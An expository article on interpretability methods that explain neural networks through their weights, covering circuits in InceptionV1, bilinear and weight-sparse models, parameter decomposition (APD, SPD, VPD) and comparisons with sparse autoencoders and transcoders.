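The saliency of the ten filters fell by 80% over these steps. The seal alone did not explain the error. The researchers noticed that ImageNet's killer whales often appear with man-made structures that resemble the boat, so the network may have learned to associate the "killer whale" label with a sea animal and a structure appearing together. When they pasted the salient region onto 40 other photographs of great white sharks, the "killer whale" score rose in 39 of them, but by an average of only 3.75%.

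A larger test gave similar results. Hiding the most salient pixels outside the labelled object raised the average confidence in the correct class and lowered it in the wrong class. Hiding the same number of random pixels had no significant effect.

The method needs the correct label, so it can diagnose known mistakes but cannot warn of new ones. Raw weight gradients also change if someone rescales the weights, even if every output stays the same. Researchers have since traced behaviour to particular weights in language models too. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) cite a finding by Orgad and colleagues (2026) that generating harmful text depends on a compact set of weights, which researchers can remove. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim object that every such approach needs a target behaviour in advance, and that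 none explains everything a model contains.

### Reading weights like a program

Finding the responsible filter also does not show what the filter computes. Olah proposes a way to work this out by comparing a network's parameters to a compiled program. Olah also likens the architecture to the processor that runs the program, and a neuron to a variable in memory. Someone who reverse-engineers a program has to decide where in memory one variable ends and the next begins, and then work out what each one represents. If researchers can do the same for a network's activations, they can read each weight on its own, as a link between two things they understand.

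Olah also gives a reason to hope that neurons are the right variables. Processors operate on bytes, which encourages programmers to store one thing per byte. Similarly, functions such as ReLU operate on one neuron at a time, which may make training more likely to give each feature its own neuron. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, and he describes them as a serious obstacle.

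Between 2020 and 2021, a group of researchers tried to read the weights of InceptionV1, an image classifier. In the article that opened the project, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, in *Zoom In*, claimed that studying the connections between neurons can uncover meaningful algorithms in the weights. They called their subject circuits, which are groups of neurons together with the weights that connect them. *Visualizing Weights* sets out the procedure:

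1. Choose a neuron and find the earlier neurons that have the largest weights into it.
2. Work out what each of these neurons responds to, usually by feature visualisation. The resulting pictures take the place of variable names.
3. Draw the weights from each earlier neuron as a small grid, since a filter has a separate weight for each relative position.

One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cars. Its weights show that it detects them by windows in the upper part of its field of view and wheels in the lower part. A heatmap could show that the windows and wheels mattered in one image of a car, but the weights also give the rule for their arrangement, which applies to every image.

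In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) worked out InceptionV1's algorithm for detecting curves from its weights and rebuilt it as an artificial neural network. This is a demanding test of an explanation, because if they had seriously misread the weights, the rebuilt neurons would not have detected curves.

To study connections that run through several layers, the researchers multiplied the weight matrices of neighbouring layers and ignored the nonlinear functions in between. They called the results expanded weights. In the two-neuron network, the expanded weight from x₁ to the output is 2·3 = 6, and the one from x₂ is −1·3 + 1·(−1) = −4. These values are correct only where both neurons are active. If v were 3 instead of −1, the expanded weight from x₂ would be −3 + 3 = 0, but x₂ would still lower the output when only h₁ was active and raise it when only h₂ was.

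The same cancellation occurs in InceptionV1. Some of its neurons detect boundaries between finely and coarsely patterned areas, whichever side the fine pattern is on. Neurons two layers earlier that respond to fine patterns excite these boundary detectors in some images and inhibit them in others. The expanded weights average these effects to almost zero, so the neurons appear unconnected even though the influence is strong.

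The researchers mostly looked at the largest weights and left the long tail of small ones aside. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) measures what such a tail contributes. The one-layer transformer in this study has 2.9 million parameters, which multiply out to about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs. Its researchers estimated how much each virtual weight affects the model's predictions. Removing the 70% with the least estimated effect raised the loss by only about 0.01, from roughly 3.3. Removing the smallest weights instead raised the loss far more.

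Researchers can therefore discard much of the tail if they rank weights by effect rather than size. But many weights remain. In a random sample, 47.6% of the virtual weights improved the model's predictions on average. Counting only weights with a statistically clear benefit still leaves tens of millions in a one-layer model. Interpreting weights individually can also mislead, as it does with expanded weights. For example, one feature activates at line breaks in computer code, but its largest positive weights come from positions in the text. Position also affects the feature through attention, and the two contributions add up to a nearly constant value. Negative weights, which stop the feature from responding to other kinds of blank space, mattered most.

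### Networks with readable weights

Since ordinary training leaves weights so hard to read, some researchers have changed the network instead. A bilinear layer replaces functions such as ReLU with multiplication. In the notation of *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), it computes

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

where W and V are weight matrices and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Multiplying out the brackets turns any output of the layer into a sum over pairs of inputs, Σᵢⱼ Bᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ, and the coefficients Bᵢⱼ depend only on the weights. The two-neuron network needed four formulas, one for each combination of active and inactive neurons, whereas a bilinear layer has one formula for every input.

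Eigendecomposition rewrites this sum as Σₖ λₖ(eₖ·x)². Each eₖ is a pattern of inputs, and λₖ determines how strongly that pattern raises or lowers the output. For example, a unit that computes x₁x₂ equals ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)². The first term raises the output when the inputs agree, and the second lowers it when they differ. At (2, 1), the output is 9/4 − 1/4 = 2. If only a few of the λₖ are large, their patterns describe nearly everything the output depends on.

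In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) found this kind of simple structure in toy tasks, image classifiers and language models, and report that bilinear layers perform competitively with the usual ones. The patterns come from the weights alone, so they do not depend on which example inputs are chosen. However, only single layers are this simple. Each additional bilinear layer doubles the number of inputs multiplied together in each term, so the formula for a deep network soon becomes unmanageable.

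In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections for a researcher to follow.

Researchers tested sparse models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to match the one that opened a piece of text. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could still do it with everything else held at its average activation. These circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same overall loss. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

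The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes (neurons or similar single channels) and nine connections. In the first layer, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later layer contains an attention head, which is a unit that copies information between positions in the text. This head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. The model then predicts the matching mark.

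Another circuit counts how deeply lists are nested, and the researchers used it to predict a failure. The model detects opening brackets and averages this signal over the preceding text, so a very long list should dilute the signal until the model treats a nested list as flat. The model made this error when tested, as did dense models of similar ability. Bushnaq and colleagues hope that explaining parameters will allow this kind of prediction about unfamiliar inputs.

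Weight-sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability, partly because graphics processors are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers. A member of the team writes in *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that sparse weights guarantee the absence of interference weights, but at a "terrible cost". Gao and colleagues struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and do not expect the method to produce or fully explain the most capable models.

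They therefore tried to explain dense models with sparse ones, by training a sparse model alongside "bridges" that translate its activations into those of a dense model. When they changed the channel that carries the type of quotation mark in the sparse model and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to predict the other mark. A second attempt on a different task had a weaker effect. They call these results preliminary.

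Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the main experiment on models trained on simple stories. The sparse models again mostly had smaller circuits, but Drori doubts that the circuits match what the full models do. He tested a nonsense task in which the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time, compared with about 10 nodes for the sensible task of choosing "he" or "she". The search can apparently assemble a circuit for something the model never learned if it has enough parts to choose from.

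In another test, the model had to choose the pronoun that matched the first of two people in a sentence. Drori ran the circuit search only on sentences with one man and one woman, where picking the opposite of the second person's gender also works. On sentences with two people of the same gender, the full model was still right 81% of the time, so it could not have been relying on that shortcut, but many of the extracted circuits were almost always wrong. Drori had switched nodes off completely instead of holding them at their average, which gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. He blames the search procedure and leaves open whether sparse training itself is a good idea.

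### Whether a single weight has a single job

All of these approaches face the objection that one weight may take part in many circuits and do something different in each. If so, an explanation that names the weight for one behaviour is incomplete, and an engineer who changes the weight will disturb the others. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested how often a weight has one describable use across all of a model's text. They switched off a single weight, found the words whose predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. They then checked the rule with two quantities:

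recovery = 1 − (L_rule − L₀) / (L_off − L₀)

inverse = 1 − (L_other − L₀) / (L_off − L₀)

L₀ is the normal loss, and L_off is the loss with the weight switched off everywhere. L_rule is the loss with the weight switched on only where the rule applies, and L_other is the loss with it switched on only where the rule does not apply. A good rule has a recovery near 1 and an inverse near 0. The researchers required a recovery of at least 0.75 and an inverse of at most 0.25, and rejected any rule that applied to more than half of the text.

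They sampled nonzero weights from four small models and tested every rule on text that had played no part in writing it:

| Model | Passed on one new sample of text | Passed reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on simple stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense, trained on varied text | 5.0% | 0.4% |

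One weight in the Python model matters almost only at the words "import" and "from". A neuron in the same model seems to detect numbers, but its nine incoming weights serve separate purposes, such as detecting one-digit, two-digit or three-digit numbers. In this case, the weights describe the model's behaviour in more detail than the neuron does.

The percentages changed by up to about 30 points when a different language model wrote the rules, although the order of the four models stayed the same. The rules could refer only to nearby words, so a weight with a clear but more abstract use would have failed. Even a rule that passes describes only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

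Whole neurons may be better units than these figures suggest. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits made of ordinary neurons in language models can be as sparse as circuits made of features from sparse autoencoders, which researchers developed because they thought neurons mixed too many concepts to be useful units. But a circuit with few neurons can still involve many weights, and the objection largely holds for single weights in dense networks. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim accept it themselves, and hope to apply their test to frontier models once someone has found better units, such as components spread over many weights.

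## Splitting the whole parameter vector into components

If one weight takes part in several computations, an explanation may need units that cut across weights. Parameter decomposition looks for them by rewriting the network's full parameter vector θ as a sum of vectors of the same length:

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

Each P is a parameter component and should hold one mechanism, a part of the computation that the network uses on only some inputs. Braun and colleagues give the example of a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The weights that store this fact may be spread across many neurons and several layers, but together they make up one direction in parameter space. On inputs where the network uses the fact, changing the parameters along that direction changes the output. On any other input, removing the component should have no effect.

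The six parameters of the two-neuron network, in the order a, b, c, d, u, v, split like this:

θ = (2, −1, 1, −3, 3, −1)

P₁ = (2, −1, 0, 0, 3, 0)

P₂ = (0, 0, 1, −3, 0, −1)

P₁ alone is enough for the input (2, 1), and P₂ alone is enough for (0, 4). An input such as (3, 4) activates both neurons and needs both components. Removing only part of P₂ also leaves the output at (2, 1) unchanged. Multiplying every value in P₂ by a factor m between 0 and 1 gives h₂ an input of m − 3m, which is never positive, so the neuron stays off.

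A search for the smallest number of components in use would also keep the bias d in the same component as c and v. Removing d alone changes the output at (2, 1), so if d formed a third component, the network would need two components for that input instead of one.

Here each component corresponds to one neuron, because each neuron does one job. In larger networks this need not be true, since several components can use the same neuron. Components can also share a single weight. For example, if a weight is 2, 1.5 of it can belong to one mechanism and 0.5 to another.

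### Attribution-based parameter decomposition

Braun and colleagues published the first method of this kind, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), in January 2025. They start from the principle that the shortest description of some data is the best one, and derive three requirements. The components should be faithful, meaning that they add up to the network's parameters. They should be minimal, so that as few of them as possible are needed to reproduce the output on any one input. And each should be simple, using as little computational machinery as possible. Without the last requirement, the whole network could count as a single component and meet the first two.

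APD trains the components on one loss for each requirement:

L_faithful = mean squared difference between θ and ΣP_c

L_minimal = D(f(x; θ), f(x; κ))

L_simple = Σ |λ|ᵖ, with p between 0 and 1

In the second loss, κ is the sum of the k components that matter most for the input x, and D measures how far the output with κ is from the original output. APD uses gradients to find those k components. The simplest version multiplies each parameter's gradient by its value in the component and adds up the products. At (2, 1) this gives P₁ a score of 6·2 + 3·(−1) + 3·3 = 18 and P₂ a score of 0. The ranking is right, but removing P₁ lowers the output by only 9. The score is too high because it is a linear estimate, and P₁ contains weights from two layers, which multiply each other.

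The third loss adds up the singular values λ of the weight matrices in each active component. A matrix's rank is the number of its singular values above zero, and it counts the independent patterns the matrix can pass on. A rank-one matrix responds to one pattern of incoming activations and produces one pattern of outgoing ones. In the first layer, P₁ has a rank-one matrix that responds to 2x₁ − x₂ and writes the result to h₁. The penalty is higher for a component that uses high-rank matrices or many layers. APD leaves the biases out of the split and keeps them active for every input, so in practice the −3 would belong to neither component.

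Braun and colleagues tested APD on three toy models, small networks for which they thought they knew the right answer. The first squeezes several features into a layer with fewer dimensions and then reconstructs them:

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each feature has its own column in W. Only a few features are present at a time, so most columns are unused on any one input, and each column should be its own mechanism. The researchers tried five features in two dimensions and 40 features in ten. APD found components that pointed in almost exactly the same directions as the columns but were about 11% too short in the first case and 7% in the second. Standard matrix factorizations could not have found these components, because they split a matrix with two rows into at most two pieces, and the first case needs five.

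The second toy model has 50 neurons and has to compute xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ) for each of 100 inputs. A connection that bypasses the neurons supplies the xᵢ, so the neurons have to produce 100 ReLU functions, twice as many as there are neurons. Braun and colleagues call this compressed computation. APD found a component for each of the 100 functions, spread over the neurons that the network used for that function. Switching off half of the components barely changed the output when those for the current input stayed on, but changed it a great deal when the half included them. But some components also held part of a second function.

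In the third model, the 50 neurons were divided between two layers. APD again found components for single functions, and these spanned both layers, but more components than before mixed two functions.

APD took too much memory and compute to use on much larger networks. Every component is as long as θ, so a thousand components for a network of 67 million parameters would take 67 billion numbers. APD was also so sensitive to its settings that the researchers often had to tune it extensively before it found the right answer, and the version with five features worked only after they changed how it computed the attributions. They also had to choose k in advance, although nobody knows how many mechanisms a realistic network uses on an input. A more basic difficulty is that rank is defined for a single matrix. If one network does a computation in one layer and another spreads it over two, APD may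 treat the second as more complex.

### Learning which parts an input needs

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, introduced a cheaper successor, SPD. Instead of training components as long as θ, it splits each weight matrix W into rank-one pieces called subcomponents:

W ≈ Σ U_c V_cᵀ

V_c is the pattern the subcomponent reads from the incoming activations, and U_c is the pattern it writes. A 768 by 3,072 weight matrix has about 2.4 million entries, but each subcomponent needs only 768 + 3,072 = 3,840 numbers. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for overlapping computations. Subcomponents that are always active together can later be joined into a full parameter component.

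SPD also drops the gradient scores and the fixed k. For each subcomponent and each input, it predicts a causal importance g between 0 and 1. A value of 0 means that removing any part of the subcomponent should not change the output, and a value of 1 means that the network needs all of it. Computing these values exactly would take far too many runs of the network, so a very small neural network learns to predict each one from how strongly the input activates V_c.

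The predictions then undergo a test. SPD multiplies each subcomponent by a mask m, a random number between g and 1, and runs the network with the altered weights:

W′ = Σ m_c U_c V_cᵀ

If g is 0 for a subcomponent the network needs, the mask will usually shrink it and the output will be wrong. Predicting 1 for every subcomponent would avoid such errors, so another loss, the sum of gᵖ over all subcomponents, pushes the importances down. One further loss keeps the sum of the subcomponents close to the original weights, and another repeats the masking test on one layer at a time, which gives a less noisy signal.

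On the superposition toy models, SPD recovered the columns more accurately than APD had:

| Toy model | Match in direction, APD | Match in direction, SPD | Length relative to the true column, APD | Length relative to the true column, SPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.893 | 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 1.000 | 0.935 | 1.010 |

A match of 1 means the same direction, and a relative length of 1 means the same size. Bushnaq and colleagues also inserted a matrix into the middle of the model. This matrix passes its two-dimensional input on unchanged, and a method that rewards sparsity alone might cut it into one piece per feature. APD failed on this model. SPD had 20 subcomponents available for each matrix, but it used five for the features and two for the added matrix, which is the minimum for a matrix of rank two.

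### Whether the toy models have known answers

APD and SPD split the compressed-computation model differently. Both split the neurons' input matrix into 100 parts, one per function. APD also split their output matrix into 100 parts, but SPD found 50 subcomponents there that were nearly always active together, so they amount to one component of rank 50.

Bushnaq and colleagues write that they were at first unsure which answer was right. They now think APD's was wrong because k was badly chosen. Yet when they set the penalty on importances too high, SPD gave a similar answer, splitting the outgoing matrix into roughly one subcomponent per function. They reject that result because the importances fell far below 1 and the masked network reproduced the original less well. This is a sensible reason, but it relies on the method's own losses, and a toy model was supposed to supply an answer that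 did not depend on them.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, question what the network had learned. With 50 neurons, the obvious solution is to compute 50 of the functions perfectly and ignore the others, which gives an average loss of 0.0833 per function. The network's loss was lower, which suggested that it was computing all 100 at once.

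They trace the advantage to a detail of the design. The network stores its 100 inputs as random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions. These directions are not quite perpendicular, so reading one input back also picks up traces of the others. The neurons have to correct for these traces as well, and their real task is therefore

y = ReLU(x) + Mx

where M is a matrix that mixes the inputs. Without M, the network did no better than the obvious solution on sparse inputs. With a larger M, its advantage grew, up to a point. A network trained with M lost its advantage as soon as the researchers continued its training without M, so M had not merely helped it to find a good solution. The neurons also read and wrote mostly in the 50 directions that were most prominent in M.

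Stefan Heimersheim, one of the developers of APD, co-wrote this critique. It undermines the claim that made the network an interesting test, which is that it computes 100 functions in superposition. It does not show that APD misread the network's weights, since the components matched the neurons that the network used for each input. Braun and colleagues had chosen the name "compressed computation" because they suspected that it might differ from computation in superposition. Their two-layer model has the same task and the same random directions, so the objection probably applies to it too. The firmest remaining evidence for APD and SPD comes from the models with one column per feature.

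Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) provide a better candidate for the test in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*. They removed the connection around the neurons and trained the network on the fourth power of its errors instead of the square, which penalizes ignoring a function more heavily. When squared, errors of 1 and 0 total 1, nearly the same as the 0.98 for errors of 0.7 and 0.7, but with fourth powers the totals are 1 and 0.48. The network trained on squares still ignored half of the functions, while the one trained on fourth powers computed all 100 about equally well. The best solution that gave each neuron one function had a loss about 26 times higher.

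In the new network, each function has a code of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to the codes of 10 to 12 functions. To check this, the researchers took the activations that one input produced and placed them on the neurons of another input's code. Whenever the two codes had the same length, the network's strongest output was the one for the second code. Some of the exact weights remain unexplained. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plan to try APD and SPD on this network, where they can compare a decomposition with a structure found by other means.

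Other work has varied the method or applied it to transformers. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes Local Loss Landscape Decomposition, which also looks for directions in parameter space that matter only on some inputs, but its components must add up to the gradients of individual examples rather than to the weights. Researchers have applied SPD to one layer of GPT-2 small, an early language model. In a toy transformer, parameter decomposition has recovered induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it.

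### Choosing the worst ablations

In April 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues presented adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD, because the abbreviation APD was already in use) and applied it to a whole small language model. VPD keeps SPD's rank-one subcomponents, causal importances and masks, but it tests the importances much more severely.

An extreme case they describe shows most clearly why severity is needed. Suppose each training example gets its own component, chosen so that this component alone gives the right output on that example. The component has an importance of 1 on its example and 0 on every other input. A final component, with an importance of 0 on every input, makes up the difference so that all the components sum to θ. This decomposition is faithful and uses one component per input, but it is only a lookup table and can be built without examining how the network works.

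Such a decomposition passes a test that removes all the unimportant components at once, but fails one that can remove them in any combination, because the invented components left switched on would make the output wrong. A decomposition into real mechanisms should pass both tests, since an unused mechanism does nothing whether it is on, off or half on. Passing the second test also lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of components explains the output on one input and another set explains it on a second, a network containing both sets should give approximately the right output on each.

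No one can test every combination, and random masks may miss the harmful ones. VPD therefore also searches for them. Starting from the permitted masks, it uses gradients to change them step by step in whatever way damages the output most. It can shrink a subcomponent only as far as its importance allows, so one with an importance of 1 is safe. The full loss has five terms, each multiplied by a weight β that the researchers choose:

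L_VPD = β₁L_adversarial + β₂L_stochastic + β₃L_importance + β₄L_frequency + β₅L_delta

| Term | What it penalises | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the output under the most harmful masks that the search finds | Making sure that unimportant parts really are unused |
| Stochastic reconstruction | Changes in the output under random masks | The same, over a wider range of masks |
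| Importance minimality | High importances, through the sum of gᵖ | Using few subcomponents on each input |
| Frequency minimality | Subcomponents that are important on many inputs | Separating unrelated mechanisms |
| Delta-L2 | The difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents | Staying faithful to the parameters |

The first two terms measure the change in output by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of next-word probabilities are the same and grows as they differ more. The last term concerns Δ, which is what remains of a weight matrix after subtracting all its subcomponents. VPD treats Δ as an extra component, so the components add up exactly to the matrix by definition. It gives Δ an importance of 0 everywhere, which means the network should work without it on every input.

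The frequency term is new as well, and it corrects a weakness of rank-one pieces. Two mechanisms that the network never uses together can sometimes merge into a single matrix that is still of rank one. The importance term does not discourage this, because one subcomponent in use at eight places costs the same as two subcomponents in use at four places each. If S is the total of gᵖ for one subcomponent over a batch of text, the frequency term adds a cost proportional to

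S × log₂(1 + S)

For one subcomponent that is fully important at eight places, this comes to 8 × log₂9, or about 25.4. For two that are fully important at four places each, it is 2 × 4 × log₂5, or about 18.6, so separating them gives a lower total. Splitting a mechanism that the network always uses as a whole would not lower the total, because the network would need both halves at all eight places. Bushnaq and colleagues do not claim that this is the best measure of simplicity. They still saw some subcomponents that seemed to do two unrelated things, depending on whether the incoming activations were strongly positive or strongly negative.

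### A language model in ten thousand pieces

The language model is a transformer with four layers and 67 million parameters, trained on part of The Pile, a large collection of text. VPD decomposed its 24 attention and neuron matrices, which hold about 28 million parameters, and left out the matrices that turn tokens into activations and activations back into tokens. The decomposition started with 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 were "alive" at the end, meaning their average importance was above one millionth. At each position in a text, an average of 205 subcomponents, or 2.1% of those alive, had an importance above zero.

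Many subcomponents have a recognisable role. One in the second layer responds to the word "it", another to conjunctions such as "and" and "but", and another to line breaks. Most subcomponents in the attention matrices span several heads. For example, several heads in the second layer attend to the previous few tokens. The researchers traced this behaviour to one subcomponent in the query matrix, which sets what a position looks for, and one in the key matrix, which sets what the other positions are matched on. When they removed query subcomponents one at a time, only the removal of this one caused a large drop in attention to recent tokens. Someone studying one head at a time would have found the same mechanism several times.

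To see how much of the model's ability the subcomponents capture, the researchers ran it without Δ and with different masks. Besides the loss, they report how much of the original training the model had needed to reach the same loss:

| Subcomponents in use | Loss | Share of training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
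| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each multiplied by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The two measures give different impressions. A loss of 2.94 is only 0.23 above the original model's, but the original model had reached that loss after 11.8% of its training. Later training improved the loss slowly, and much of what it added disappears when only the important subcomponents are kept. Even leaving out Δ, which hardly affects the loss, is equivalent to losing 17.6% of the training compute. Still, about 2% of the living subcomponents at each position are enough to predict text nearly as well as the full model, measured by loss, and most of the text generated this way resembles the original model's.

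The random masks did better than removing everything unimportant. They leave subcomponents with an importance of 0 at half strength on average, so these unimportant subcomponents still contribute something when enough of them are present. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest replacing the nearly binary importances with a scale that would let a user choose between a short, rough description and a longer, more accurate one.

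It is hard to judge whether 8% to 27% is good, because few researchers report this measure. The only other figure Bushnaq and colleagues found is 10%, for a sparse autoencoder with 16 million units whose output replaced the activations of one layer of GPT-4. VPD replaced the weights in all four layers of its model, but that model was far smaller. The comparison also assumes that both models used their training compute similarly well.

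### How far "unimportant" can be trusted

The adversarial test gives a less favourable picture. The researchers let the search for harmful masks run for different numbers of steps and measured how far the output moved from that of the original model:

| Steps of the search | Divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

After 20 steps, the model still wrote text that was not complete nonsense. At a divergence of 25, it gives almost no probability to the words that the original model predicts. These searches could shrink only the parts that VPD had marked as unimportant, so removing certain combinations of supposedly unused subcomponents destroys the model's output. The claim that an input uses only 205 subcomponents therefore holds for typical ablations but not for the worst ones.

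Bushnaq and colleagues accept that the decomposition is less robust than they would like, but they do not want it to withstand every attack. Unused subcomponents usually add a little random noise to the activations. An adversarial search can find a rare combination in which all this noise adds up, and if the method had to guard against such cases, nearly every subcomponent would count as important. They admit they have no satisfactory rule for how much robustness is enough. They suggest requiring the decomposition to withstand the ablations someone would realistically perform while studying or editing the model.

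This standard may be enough for an engineer who wants to remove one behaviour. However, robustness was required so that explanations of single inputs could be added up into an account of the whole network. The standard supports that use less well, because the combinations such an account would involve are not known in advance.

The severity of the test also affects how many subcomponents are needed to explain a single prediction. Given the text "< u , v", the model predicts a closing angle bracket. A search for the smallest set of subcomponents that still predicted the bracket with everything else switched off found 14. When those 14 were protected and adversarial masks were applied to the rest, the prediction failed completely. For the closely related prediction of a bracket straight after "u", a search under adversarial masks kept 162 subcomponents. The set of 14 leaves out most of what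 the model relies on, though it does include parts that matter. Removing two of its subcomponents from the full model lowered the bracket's probability from 0.547 to 0.046.

Even the longer list is not enough to reproduce the computation. A graph connects the subcomponents, using gradients to estimate how strongly each influenced the next. You can't calculate the model's output from this graph because it leaves out what the neurons do with the combined signals. VPD also shortens the description of the weights in use, but this is only a proxy for a short description of the computation, because two mechanisms that are equally small as matrices can differ in how hard they are to understand.

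Joining the subcomponents into complete mechanisms is also unfinished. The current procedure groups subcomponents that are important at the same position in a text. It can miss an induction head, because the head's query and key parts may act at different positions. The researchers did not tune the grouping carefully and mostly interpreted the subcomponents one by one. Grouping them afterwards also makes the adversarial test stricter than necessary, since the search can switch off one half of a mechanism and leave the other half on.

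## Explaining by activations, and how they compare with parameter components

Bushnaq and colleagues looked at the words on which a subcomponent is active to work out that it deals with conjunctions. They could not have learned this from its weights alone. Many researchers go further and explain the network in terms of the activations themselves. An activation is specific to one input, like a heatmap, but internal to the network, like a weight, so it can show what the network computed from a sentence before producing its output.

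Choosing the units is the hard part. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers usually look for directions, which are patterns of activity across many neurons.

### Directions for concepts

To build a concept activation vector, a researcher chooses a concept, such as stripes, runs the network on images with and without stripes, records the activations at one layer, and fits a linear classifier that separates the two sets. The vector is the direction in which the classifier's score for "striped" rises fastest. The gradient along this direction shows whether more "stripes" at that layer would raise or lower the network's score for a class such as "zebra".

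Suppose the concept in the two-neuron network is "x₂ exceeds 3", and the examples with and without it differ only in h₂. The vector is then (0, 1). Because y = 3h₁ − h₂, moving the activations one unit in this direction lowers the output by 1. The result is easy to understand because a person supplied the concept, but the method can only find concepts that someone thought to test.

A sparse autoencoder learns its directions from the activations, without a list of concepts. It is a separate network that rewrites a layer's activations h as a longer list of features z, most of which are zero, and then tries to rebuild h from them:

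z = ReLU(Eh + p)

ĥ = Dz + q

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

Training adjusts E, D, p and q, and λ sets the penalty for using many features at once. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the few largest values of z. Each column of D is the direction of one feature, and the full set of features is called a dictionary. A dictionary can have many more features than the layer has neurons, so it can separate features that the network stores in superposition.

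Researchers at Anthropic trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on the middle layer of the company's model Claude 3 Sonnet. According to Feedbagel's *Anthropic researchers extract interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet using sparse autoencoders* (2026), some features responded to the same concept in several languages and in images, and others related to deception or flattery. The researchers could also steer the model's behaviour with the features.

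An autoencoder describes the activations at one place in a network, but not how the network computes the next layer from them. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) addresses this with transcoders, which learn to predict the output of an MLP layer (a transformer's block of neurons) from its input. They do this using a wider set of features, few of which are active at once. The direct effect of one feature on another in a later layer is then the first feature's activation multiplied by the overlap between the direction it writes and the direction the second feature reads. Only the activation depends on the input. In models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders did at least as well as sparse autoencoders on sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability.

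### How far each approach has scaled

Activation methods have now been applied to much larger models than parameter decomposition has. In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) released tools for all sizes of its Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The project stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained over a trillion parameters in total. The release includes autoencoders and a type of transcoder for every layer (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025, *Gemma Scope 2*). The largest Gemma 3 model has about 400 times as many parameters as the model VPD decomposed.

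Companies also use these tools to examine their own leading models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) presents Claude Mythos Preview as the company's most capable model as of April 2026. *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on how the model was examined, describes a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two thirds of the way through it. The autoencoder's features had labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "security bypass", and Anthropic used gradients to find the ones that affected the model's behaviour. Bushnaq and colleagues consider their parameter-based approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale", but they have yet to show this on a large model.

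Still, running a tool on a large model is easier than understanding the model with it. Anthropic reports that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many about syntax or other things irrelevant to safety. Its researchers have tried workarounds such as comparing contrasting prompts, but still find it unwieldy to study transcripts through feature activations. They have since experimented with autoencoders for activations averaged over a whole turn of conversation. The Google DeepMind team says in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it has deprioritized fundamental research on such tools.

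### Whether a substitute describes the network

Goodfire, the company behind VPD, compares activations to a model's thoughts and argues that reading the thoughts doesn't immediately explain the computations that produced them. Transcoders do model a computation, but Bushnaq and colleagues object that their functional form differs from that of the original layer. A transcoder is wider than the layer it replaces and often uses a different nonlinear function, so it can compute things the layer could not. Parameter components stay within the original architecture, since any combination of them gives weights the network could have had.

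The two-neuron network, for example, has one formula for when only h₁ is active, another for when only h₂ is, and a third for when both are. A substitute with a separate unit for each case would always give the right output, and at (3, 4) it would need one unit where the network uses two neurons. By accuracy and sparsity, the substitute is the better explanation. But the network itself has no third unit, so nobody could edit the network by removing that unit.

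### What counts as a feature

The two sides also disagree about the word "feature". Researchers use it both for things that a network represents and for any direction that an autoencoder learns. It is unclear whether a feature is present whenever a classifier can detect it in the activations. Lee Sharkey, who helped develop APD, SPD and VPD, proposes defining a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism.

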